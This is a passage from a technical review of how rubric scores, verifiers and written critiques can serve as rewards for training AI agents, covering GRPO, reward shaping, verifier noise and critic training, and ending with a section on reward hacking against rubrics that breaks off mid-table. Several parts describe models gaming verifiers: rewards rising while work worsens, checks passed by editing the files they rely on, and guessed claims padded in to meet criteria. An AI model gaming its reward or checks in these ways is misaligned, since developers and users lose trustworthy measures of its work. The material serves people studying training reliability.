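Evaluations should report the number of tasks and the number of runs separately, because extra runs can't replace extra tasks. Claude Opus 5's average on ThinkingBox comes from 10,140 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 0.5 points. Li and colleagues treated the 20 attempts at each task as a group and got 1.9 points. That is only slightly better than the 2.1 points expected from a single attempt at each of the 507 tasks. The other 19 attempts at each task mainly helped measure the model's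 reliability.

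## Can criterion scores serve as the reward for training agents?

An evaluation can report several scores, but reinforcement learning usually needs one number per attempt. A developer has to choose the partial score, whole-task success or some mix of the two, and training will push the agent to raise whichever they choose.

### From verdicts to a reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train agents. For a task with a rubric, one round works as follows:

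1. The agent attempts the same task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the same environment.
2. A verifier judges every criterion for each attempt.
3. The training software turns the verdicts on each attempt into one reward.
4. It compares each reward with the group's average. An attempt that beats the average has a positive advantage, and one that falls short has a negative advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

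The agent then makes new attempts with the adjusted model, and the cycle repeats.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the weighted sum of the criterion scores as the basic formula for step 3. It lists *Rubrics as Rewards*, a method for training models to write better answers, as combining such a reward with GRPO. The list also includes systems that train agents, such as DR Tulu, whose rubrics change during training. Many of these methods subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting version.

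For step 4, if rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, the standard formula is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Scores are compared only within the same task, so 40% can count as good on a hard task and poor on an easy one.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose an agent attempts the memo task eight times and never completes it. With equal weights for the five criteria, the average partial score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.245.

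| Attempts | Criteria met | Partial reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +1.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | None | 0 | −1.63 | 0 | 0 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, every attempt's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from eight runs that may have taken hours. The partial reward trains it to act more like attempt 1 and less like attempt 8.

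This matters most for hard tasks. An agent that completes a task 2% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.98⁸), so the all-or-nothing reward would waste about 85% of the groups of eight.

Even when an attempt succeeds, the all-or-nothing reward does not distinguish among the failed ones. If attempt 1 had also met the fifth criterion, its advantage would be +2.65 and that of every other attempt would be −0.38. Training would then discourage the attempts that met three criteria as strongly as the one that met none.

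When rewards are partial scores, dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference between attempts as much weight as a large one. If seven attempts get the same score and the eighth gets a higher one, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65 regardless of the size of the gap. A single false pass on a rubric of 150 criteria could then count as much as a real success. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on a judge's partial scores, leaves out the division for this reason.

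### When partial credit favours the wrong strategy

Suppose an agent can build a financial model in two ways. Pasting in finished numbers always meets 70% of the criteria but never produces a usable model. Building live formulas produces a complete model 40% of the time and otherwise leaves a sheet full of errors that meets 30% of the criteria. The average partial score is 0.7 for pasting numbers and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for building formulas.

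| Reward | Paste in numbers | Build formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Whole-task success | 0 | 0.40 |
| Half partial score, half whole-task success | 0.35 | 0.49 |

If the partial score is the reward, training favours the strategy that never finishes.

The conflict could disappear as the agent improves. Within a group, the attempts with working formulas still get the highest advantage, so the agent may learn what made them work. Once it completes more than 57% of its attempts with formulas, using formulas also gives the higher partial score. But training may teach the agent to stop using formulas before it gets good at them.

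A bonus for completion reduces this danger. Adding a bonus c to the partial score of a finished task makes the formulas the better choice when 0.58 + 0.4c > 0.70, or c > 0.3. When every attempt fails, the partial scores still rank the attempts as they did without the bonus. But no single bonus suits every task. If the formulas worked only 10% of the time, their average partial score would be 0.37 and the bonus would have to exceed 3.3.

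### What reward shaping guarantees

Researchers have long given learners extra rewards on the way to a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be the share of criteria met so far. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns the extra reward

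F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. The theorem says that adding F never changes which strategies are best.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). The extra rewards over a run are then Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) and so on, which add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start) because the terms in between cancel. All attempts start from the same state. If they also end with the same potential, normally zero, they all get the same total, so the extra rewards can't favour any of them.

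A partial score used as the final reward violates this condition, because the agent keeps the credit when it stops. The theorem therefore does not apply to the financial-model example. To satisfy the condition, the training software would have to give the agent a reward of 0.2 for each criterion of the memo task as the agent meets it, then subtract the total at the end. The strategy that sometimes finishes would then be the best one again.

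But the eight failed attempts at the memo task would then all have a total reward of 0, so GRPO with one number per attempt would again have no differences in reward to learn from. Shaping can help the agent learn without changing the best strategy, but only if the algorithm uses the timing of the rewards to credit the particular actions that made progress. Even then, the theorem covers only which strategies are best, not how quickly training finds them or whether a short run finds them at all.

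Results from *ProCredit* (2026) fit this analysis. Adding progress to the score for an agent's whole attempt did not improve performance, but crediting progress to the turn in which it happened did.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) addresses the same problem in long written reasoning. It warns that training directly on progress can produce strategies that are not the best at reaching the answer. To fix this, it counts every intermediate point as reached once the solution reaches the goal, so the same strategy is best whether the reward is for progress or for reaching the goal. This helps when some strategy can reach the goal every time. In the financial-model example, finishing already earns full credit, but pasting numbers still earns a higher partial score because neither strategy finishes reliably.

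### Does partial credit help in practice?

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how partial credit can slow learning down. In their simplest case, training raises or lowers the model's tendency to produce an output y at the rate

probability of y × (reward of y − average reward)

An output the model often produces can therefore gain more than a better one it rarely produces. Suppose a model's output is half right 60% of the time, fully right 1% of the time and worthless otherwise. If half-right work earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.31.

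- The half-right output gets a push of 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.31) = 0.114.
- The fully right output gets 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.007.

With partial credit, training pushes the half-right output up about 16 times as hard as the fully right one. With an all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is 0.01, so training pushes the half-right output down slightly (−0.006) and the right one up (0.0099). Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs can stall training for arbitrarily long.

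In experiments using instructions with two constraints each, the better reward depended on the starting model. Partial credit did harm when the model was noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones.

That describes most agents on long tasks, but the theory is a weaker argument against partial credit than it may appear, because it assumes that each update's average effect is known exactly, as if the model made unlimited attempts. With a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no fully correct output, and the all-or-nothing reward provides no training signal from those groups. This suggests starting with partial credit and giving completion more weight as soon as some attempts succeed, before the model converges on partly correct outputs.

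On short tasks, it may hardly matter whether the reward gives partial credit. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small tool-using model (3 billion parameters) to answer questions, once with a reward for exact answers only and once with partial credit for overlapping words. Both versions were otherwise trained the same way and scored only on exact answers. They averaged 48.0 and 48.2 across five sets of questions. Partial credit did slightly better on two sets whose questions combine several facts, scoring 41.6 to 40.4 on HotpotQA and 22.9 to 21.1 on MuSiQue. Each question has one short answer, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with 100 criteria.

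### Training on banking tasks

Lau and colleagues tested whether BankerToolBench rubrics can be used to train agents. They trained two open models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, on 80 tasks and kept 20 for testing. The average rubric score was the only reward.

Generating the attempts took most of the computing time, about 35 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips for the smaller model and 177 hours for the larger one. The team therefore had each model make 16 attempts at every task before training and used only this fixed collection, whereas GRPO normally collects new attempts during training.

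More than half of the attempts scored zero, and over 85% scored below 10%. Even with partial credit, the smaller model got the same score on every attempt at 20 of the 80 training tasks, and the larger model did so on 8, so the team dropped those tasks. An all-or-nothing reward would probably have left the models almost nothing to learn from, since even much stronger models rarely met every critical criterion.

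The team compared two training methods. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to produce the better one, so it uses only the order of the scores.

| Average score on the 20 test tasks | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 3% |
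| After Dr. GRPO | 13% | 12% |
| After DPO | 11% | 14% |

The scores rose on tasks the models had not trained on, so the rubrics provide a usable training signal. The two methods did about equally well, which suggests that much of what the models learned may have come from how the attempts ranked.

The gains are large relative to the starting point, but the trained models still fail most of the criteria in each rubric. Part of the improvement may come from producing a file at all, since an agent that delivers no files scores zero and the trained models used tools more often. The experiment used a single training-test split with only 20 test tasks, so differences of one or two points between the methods mean little.

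A model's average score sets only an upper limit on how many tasks it completed, because the share of completed tasks can't exceed the average. A model that averages 14% can have met every criterion on at most 2 of the 20 tasks, and can have reached 80%, the score that the benchmark treats as acceptable work, on at most 3. The actual numbers could easily be zero.

The same verifier, Gandalf, provided the training rewards and graded the test tasks. If the models learned to produce work that Gandalf wrongly passes, both the rewards and the test scores would rise. The team looked through runs of the trained models and found no sign of this, but says it can't rule it out. A better check would be to have bankers grade the models' work on the 20 test tasks from before and after training.

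### Training on runs that finished

A developer can also use criteria to select good runs and train the model to imitate them. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes models that operate desktop programs and websites. They went through a broad first stage of training, then learned to reproduce the actions recorded in about 3,000 long runs, and finally underwent reinforcement learning.

Each of these runs had to pass the task's own program-based checks on the final result. Among those that passed, the team preferred difficult runs in which later steps depended on earlier results, and removed runs with broken tool calls or pointless loops. Runs in which the agent corrected its own mistake could stay, because they show the model how to recover.

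For tasks that the agents couldn't finish, the team used partial progress to obtain complete runs. One method collects notes on what worked, tests them in a separate trial and gives them to the next attempt. The other divides the task into milestones, which in an office task might be updating a record, preparing a report and exporting it as a searchable PDF. When an attempt passes a milestone, the software saves the computer's state and the agent's working memory, and later attempts start from there. At the end, the original checks cover the whole task again, including the early steps.

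This avoids the conflict between the two rewards in the financial-model example, because criteria determine where the next attempt starts, but this stage of training uses only finished tasks.

The table shows results on the 108 tasks of *OSWORLD 2.0*. Each cell gives the partial score followed by the share of completed tasks.

| Model | After the first stage | After imitating verified runs | After reinforcement learning |
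|---|---|---|---|
| Nano (9B) | 24.2% / 0.9% | 40.9% / 12.0% | 45.6% / 13.0% |
| Mini (35B) | 25.6% / 2.8% | 46.3% / 18.5% | 50.1% / 18.5% |
| Pro (397B) | 30.6% / 9.3% | 63.6% / 27.3% | 66.8% / 30.6% |

Pro's completion rate rose from 9.3% to 27.3% when it was trained to imitate finished runs, before reinforcement learning started. Both scores rose a lot for all three models. But this stage combined new tasks, stricter selection and additional training, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from requiring finished runs.

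In one task, a student has pictures of five exam questions and wants the papers they came from. Before this stage, Mini delivered a folder with five PDFs but accepted a paper that only covered the same topic as one of the questions, and scored 10%. Afterwards, it compared the exact wording, found one of the papers in the computer's trash folder and got full marks in about half as many steps. The two runs used slightly different versions of the task and settings, so they are only an example of the change and don't measure its size.

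For reinforcement learning, the team had each model try the candidate tasks at least five times and kept those on which its results varied, to avoid groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. About 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks remained.

The gains from this stage were smaller. Nano completed one more task, and Pro three or four more. Mini's partial score rose by 3.8 points, but its completion rate stayed at 18.5%. It got further on the tasks it didn't finish, where its average score rose from 34% to 39%. On benchmarks of shorter tasks, which report only success rates, all three models improved by 2 to 4 points.

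### How accurate must the verifier be?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained small models to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the rewards. The reward was the share of each problem's three unit tests that the program passed, so it resembled a rubric score. They then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems with correct tests.

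The main experiment reversed every test result for some groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, Qwen3 8B finished within one point of the same model trained on correct rewards. With 30% reversed, it lost about two points, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. The differences at 20% and 30% are smaller than the uncertainty, since the true effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

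This tolerance has a simple explanation. Reversing all results in a group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20%, the model still moves in the right direction on average, but at 60% of the normal strength. At p = 50%, the tests provide no signal.

Other kinds of errors do more damage. The table gives the best score Qwen3 8B reached in training, from a starting score of 0.487. The four kinds of random error each have a 10% rate.

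| Source of the reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| Correct tests | 0.900 |
| Errors that reverse one test for all attempts | 0.893 |
| Errors that reverse all tests for all attempts | 0.891 |
| Errors that reverse all tests for one attempt | 0.864 |
| Errors that reverse one test for one attempt | 0.854 |
| Judge model with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Judge model with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |

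Errors lowered performance by about one point when all attempts shared them, and by about four when they affected attempts separately. Most of these results come from only one or two training runs, but the pattern makes sense because separate errors change how attempts rank within a group.

Real verifiers make some errors that affect every attempt equally and others that favour some attempts over the rest. If a verifier applies a criterion too literally and fails all eight attempts on it, they all lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If it treats a confident closing message as evidence of success, attempts with such messages move up the ranking. The second error is far more harmful to training, even when both are equally common in a test of the verifier's accuracy.

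The experiment also leaves out the persistent errors that real verifiers make. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, so the errors tended to average out. A verifier that consistently misses a particular fault rewards answers containing it every time, and the model can learn to produce them. Plesner and colleagues don't claim that their results hold for such errors, and they set no minimum accuracy for a verifier.

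Studies on mathematics problems disagree about whether incorrect rewards harm training. Plesner and colleagues cite one study in which Qwen models learned even from incorrect rewards, and a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which concludes that noise hurts training. Another study found that training improved when the verifier rejected fewer correct answers.

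For long rubrics, partial rewards need a much less accurate verifier than all-or-nothing rewards do. In the banking tests by Dücker and colleagues, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash wrongly passed 13.8% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 6.8% of met ones. If those errors were independent and a rubric had 100 equally weighted criteria, the verifier would rank an attempt that meets 55 criteria above one that meets 45 about 97% of the time. But flawless work would pass all 100 criteria only about once in 1,100 attempts, so it would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. With such a verifier, a whole-task reward has to depend on a few critical criteria or a separate verdict on the entire task.

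None of this shows that a more accurate verifier trains a better agent. Dücker and colleagues did not test this for Gandalf, and Sanayei and colleagues leave it to future work for Sauron. The experiment by Plesner and colleagues offers a first indication. Its two judge models each read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. Both recognised more than 90% of the real passes, but the smaller judge also gave more false passes. The model trained with the smaller judge improved to 0.704 early on and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising.

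Plesner and colleagues trained only one model with each judge. The judges also graded different programs, because each graded those written by the model it was helping to train. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a judge's overall accuracy from the effect of its false passes. It does show that an agent's rewards from a verifier can keep rising while its work gets worse.

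## Can written critiques teach an agent more than a score does?

A score ranks an attempt but doesn't show what to change. A verifier that has opened the files can often supply that information in a critique, a written account of the work's problems, where they are, and the evidence for them.

Lau and colleagues describe an agent running on GPT-5.4 that made a mistake in a merger model, a spreadsheet that forecasts the finances of two companies after they combine. The agent put the cost synergies, which are the savings the companies expect from merging, in the wrong place. The verifier's verdict contained everything needed to fix the mistake.

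| Part of the critique | In this verdict |
|---|---|
| Which criterion failed | Synergies must carry through the forecast correctly |
| Where | The revenue line |
| On what evidence | The agent added $75 million of cost synergies to revenue |
| How to repair it | Reduce operating expenses instead |

This error appears in the score as one unmet criterion out of perhaps 150. An agent told only that it had lost a few points might never find it, because adding $75 million to revenue can give the same operating profit as cutting $75 million from expenses.

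Lau and colleagues trained their models on the scores alone, so their experiment doesn't show whether the critiques would have helped.

### Revising the work

The simplest use of a critique is to hand it to the agent and let it try again. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this while the agent was still working. The agent submits claims about its work as it goes. A verifier checks them in the background and returns any it can refute, with a counterexample. When the agent submits its final claim, the verifier checks the result against requirements it derived from the task without seeing the agent's work. In the mathematics and command-line tests, an agent that tried to stop without passing had to continue, up to three times per final claim.

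| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Solved only with | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Both versions of the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Only one version solved the task in 39 cases, and in 30 of those it was the version with feedback. If feedback made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 1,000 experiments. The gain is therefore very probably real, and it is a gain in finished tasks, most of them long.

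It is less clear that the content of the critiques produced the gain. The agent with feedback took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not give the plain agent the same amount of computation, so part of the gain may come from being sent back to work. On one FrontierMath problem, though, more time alone would probably not have helped. Both versions of the agent first reached the same wrong answer, which differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical check to detect. The verifier showed analytically that the answer was wrong, and the agent with feedback corrected it.

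In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the extra try, but only for questions with a single answer. After reinforcement learning, a small model still failed 29% of the training questions on all four attempts, and they asked it to revise its answers to those questions.

| Feedback on the failed answer | Questions repaired |
|---|---|
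| It is incorrect | 7.1% |
| It is incorrect, and this is the right answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

The model got another try in every case, so the written explanation must account for most of the difference. Some critiques may have worked by giving the small model a step of the solution that it couldn't have found itself.

### Choosing among several attempts

A verifier can also pick the best of several finished attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with numerical scores and passes no critique to the agent. An ordinary judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, which often leads to ties. The paper's method instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives attempt A a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives attempt B a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance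 of a 4. An ordinary judge would give both a 5, but the averages are 4.9 and 4.6, so A wins. The method also averages over several criteria and repeated readings.

| Benchmark | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 70.2% | 73.3% | – |

The method captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench attempts came from three different models, and always using the best model would have scored 76.8%, so the practical gain there is only 1.4 points.

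One of their cases shows how a score can lose information in the text. Two agents sped up a slow database query, but only one checked its new query against the original on the real database, and the other's answer was wrong. The verifier's written reasoning mentioned this but described the difference mildly, and an ordinary judge on a five-point scale gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials. With probabilities and a 20-point scale, the correct attempt won 77 times. Breaking the judge's ties at random would have given it about 56 wins.

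Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to track an agent's progress during a run. But the score rose almost as steadily in failed runs (a rank correlation of 0.77 with the step number) as in successful ones (0.85), so a rising score is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

Sun and colleagues tested whether selecting among an agent's attempts by evidence works better than selecting by score. Their verifier runs checks on each attempt's final state and ranks the attempts by how well the evidence supports them. On the 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both passing and failing attempts, it picked a passing one for 30. Kwok and colleagues' score-based method did so for 24 with the same model, and for about 28 in its strongest published setup, which used another model. The comparison favored the verifier, because Sun and colleagues gave credit if any of the attempts tied for first place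 had passed, and the verifier's coarse verdicts tie much more easily than continuous scores do.

When the verifier's verdict differs from the benchmark's, the error can also be in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench gave full marks to a program for finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with some extremely large entries, for which the program broke the task's stated condition. Anyone can rerun the program on that input, which makes it more useful to the developer than a lower score would have been.

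### Rewriting the agent's instructions

The lessons from a revision are lost when the next task begins, unless someone stores them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, store them in the agent's instructions and leave the model unchanged. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a few training tasks with its current instructions.
2. The evaluator returns a score and a text for each, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria.
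3. A language model reads the instructions, the traces and the feedback, and rewrites the instructions.
4. If the new version scores better on the same few tasks, it joins a pool of candidates and gets a larger test.

The next round draws on versions that are best on at least one task, and usually doesn't start from the one with the best average. This preserves useful lessons from otherwise mediocre instructions. For the merger model, such a lesson might be "subtract cost savings from expenses, and never add them to revenue".

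Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trains the model's weights on scores alone. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Six-task average | HotpotQA | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Attempts per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2 | 42.3 | 27.3 | – |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 43.3 | 38.0 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 62.3 | 32.0 | 3,936 on average |

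GEPA did better on five of the six benchmarks with about a sixth of the attempts. It did worse only on AIME, perhaps because good advice can't replace mathematical skill that a small model lacks. Instructions written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, so the lessons were not specific to one model.

The comparison changes two things at once, since GEPA learns from text and edits instructions, while GRPO learns from scores and edits weights. GEPA gained 12.4 points on four of the benchmarks, but only 6.1 when it always rewrote the version with the best average score. Both variants used the same kind of feedback, so part of the gain came from the search strategy rather than the text alone.

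These tasks involve answering questions, following instructions or doing a few rounds of searching. Results on them don't show whether better instructions would help an agent finish a five-hour banking task.

### Changing the model's weights

An agent can get better at using critiques without getting better at the task. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer, read a larger model's critique and answer again, rewarding both answers. On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the model's first answers, before seeing a critique, were right 35% of the time, compared with 37% after ordinary training on scores alone.

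Song and colleagues trained the model to produce its revised answer from the original question alone, so that its first answers would reflect the critique. That raised accuracy on the puzzles to 80%. Training the model both to earn the reward and to predict the critique reached 88%. The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller. On one test, score-only training reached 53%, while the two methods reached 55% and 57%.

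Critique-GRPO also trains on revised answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model uses critiques to revise them, and some of the revisions join the group. Without these revisions, GRPO would have only failures to learn from. The averages below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
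| GRPO | 41.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only that the answer is incorrect | 44.6 |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the right answer | 45.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques | 47.1 |

The best version, which used detailed critiques, scored 4.4 points higher than Dr. GRPO and 2.5 points higher than a version whose critiques said only "incorrect". In another test, Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. Adding critiques and one random revision raised the score by 0.6 points, picking better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to correct but unfamiliar revisions added 3.1. A critique can lead the model to a solution it would rarely find alone, but the training method has to make good use of that solution.

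**Self-distillation** uses the feedback without asking for a revision. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the same model acts as student and teacher. The student writes an answer. The teacher then sees the feedback and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The advantage of a token is

A = ln(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

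In one of their examples, the task was to return all numbers from 1 to n, and the model wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. It was then given feedback that it should not include n. Suppose this feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 80% to 20%. The advantage for "+ 1" is then ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, while a token that the feedback doesn't affect gets 0. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage. For the merger model, self-distillation could discourage the step that put savings into revenue and leave the good steps alone, if the model understood the critique.

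On 131 programming problems, self-distillation reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 41.2%. Training used half of each problem's tests and the evaluation used all of them, apparently on the same problems, so the result is weak evidence of how either method would do on new problems. The feedback consisted of error messages and, where available, a correct solution from another attempt. Partway through training, error messages alone gave 39.9%, correct solutions alone 42.6%, and both together 48.3%. Self-distillation needs a model that can interpret feedback, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did worse than GRPO.

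The feedback can also come from a critic, as in the self-distillation baseline in *MulFeRL* (2026), which uses critiques by GPT-4o. But text feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied self-distillation to code for graphics chips and scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. The paper's explanation is that the reward already measured small improvements. A score over 150 criteria is also much more detailed than a pass or fail, so critiques may add less to rubric rewards than to pass-or-fail rewards.

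All the experiments here that updated a model's weights used puzzles, exam questions, creative writing or short programs. None trained an agent on critiques of long work, such as a spreadsheet and a presentation graded with a shared rubric, so the case for doing that relies on results from single answers.

### Should a critic be right or useful?

The critics in most of these experiments had no special training. Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, Song and colleagues used a large Qwen model, and Sun and colleagues used several instances of GPT-5.6 Luna with different instructions.

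Earlier work relied more on written principles and imitation. Shan and Shao begin their history with Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback on answers according to a fixed list of principles. By 2024, critique models were writing detailed feedback for a particular task. Other methods from 2024 and 2025 trained models to copy collected critiques, or the revisions that followed them. When Zhang and colleagues tried three such methods on the small Qwen model, they averaged between 34.8 and 35.7, well below the 41.2 from GRPO.

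Reinforcement learning can reward a critic for being right, either by matching a human label or by finding a fault that someone planted, or it can reward the critic with the score of the revised work. The two rewards can favour different critiques of the same spreadsheet, as in these invented examples.

| Critique of the merger model | Is it right? | Does the revision improve? |
|---|---|---|
| "Combined revenue is wrong." | Yes | Perhaps not, since the agent may not find the cause |
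| "The savings are in revenue. Subtract them from expenses." | Yes | Probably |
| "A heading uses the wrong font." | Yes | Slightly |
| "Delete the forecast and start again." | No, most of it is sound | Perhaps, if the second try goes better |

A critic rewarded only for being right can score well with vague or trivial complaints. If it is rewarded with the score of the agent's revised answer instead, it has no incentive to report a serious fault that the agent can't fix, and it may learn to just give the agent the answer. Its reward also depends on the agent's skill, because a perfect critique earns nothing if the agent fails to fix the answer. And if the first answer was already right, any critique that does no harm gets full reward. Rewarding the revised score minus the original fixes only this last problem.

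Song and colleagues trained a model to critique its own answers, rewarding each critique according to the score of the revised answer. In mathematics, this hardly changed how much the model improved when it revised its answers. Training it to predict a larger model's critiques helped considerably more. This suggests that the revised answer's score alone may be too weak a signal to teach good criticism, but it is a single result with one small model.

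A small, specialised critic can be as useful as a much larger model. In Critique-GRPO, critiques from DeepCritic, which has 7 billion parameters, led to an average score of 48.0, compared with 47.1 for critiques from GPT-4o and 46.8 for those from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B also learned about as much from its own critiques (68.1) as from step-by-step critiques by another model (68.3). These comparisons measure how useful the critics were, not how often each was right.

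A reasonable compromise would be to reward useful critiques only when a check confirms their evidence. Sauron's receipts, which link each verdict to its sources, would make that check easier, but nobody in the work described here has tested this as a way to train critics.

### When a critique misleads

A wrong critique can be as detailed and confident as a right one. In two of the six mistakes in the selection test by Sun and colleagues, the verifier treated a failing attempt as verified because the checks relied on files the agent had changed. In two others, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only attempt that had passed.

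False complaints matter more as the work gets better. For example, a verifier using a rubric with 150 criteria might catch 90% of unmet criteria and wrongly fail 2% of met ones.

| Unmet criteria | Real faults in the critique | False complaints | Share of complaints that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 2 | 4% |
| 15 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 17% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 52% |

An agent that acts on every complaint would improve a rough draft but might spoil a nearly finished one. An agent should check the evidence a complaint cites before changing anything, and be free to reject the complaint.

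Critiques can also reveal answers from the rubric. In another verdict on the merger model, the verifier wrote that the synergies for 2026 were "not shown as $30M pre-tax". The agent could then type 30 into the cell without building the calculation behind it. Learned instructions can reveal answers too. One set written by GEPA contained the example "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which looks like a detail from a training question. Agrawal and colleagues tested on separate questions, so memorised details would not have helped much. When an agent revises the same piece of work, an evaluator could base the critique on some of the criteria and measure improvement on the rest.

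Even a correct critique may not lead to finished work. Suppose five of the 150 criteria are unmet, the critique has a 90% chance of listing each fault, and the agent has a 90% chance of repairing each fault listed. If these chances are independent and the repairs cause no new faults, the partial score rises from 96.7% to 99.4% on average, but the chance of fixing all five faults is only (0.9 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 35%. That fits the low repair rate in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, where the agents also knew what had failed.

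Repairs can also cause new faults. Once the agent moves the $75 million out of revenue, every slide that quotes the combined revenue is out of date, but the critique listed only the spreadsheet.

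## What goes wrong when agents are trained hard against a rubric?

A verifier's mistake can affect thousands of attempts during training, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a high reward more common. Reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the model gets no better at the intended task, can happen without any intent to cheat.

With a rubric, this can happen in two ways, which need different fixes. Suppose one criterion requires the memo to give the growth rate and explain its cause. If the verifier passes memos that give only the rate, the agent has no reason to learn to explain the cause. A more accurate verifier would solve that problem. The second problem can occur even if the verifier makes no mistakes. If no criterion penalises unsupported claims, the agent can fill the memo with guesses in the hope that some of them meet a criterion, and the verifier will reward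 those that do.

### When the verifier credits unmet criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a language-model verifier marked as met. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

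Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the verifier newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 8 of them, the rate is 40%.

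| Training verifier | Agreement with the panel before training, medicine / science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
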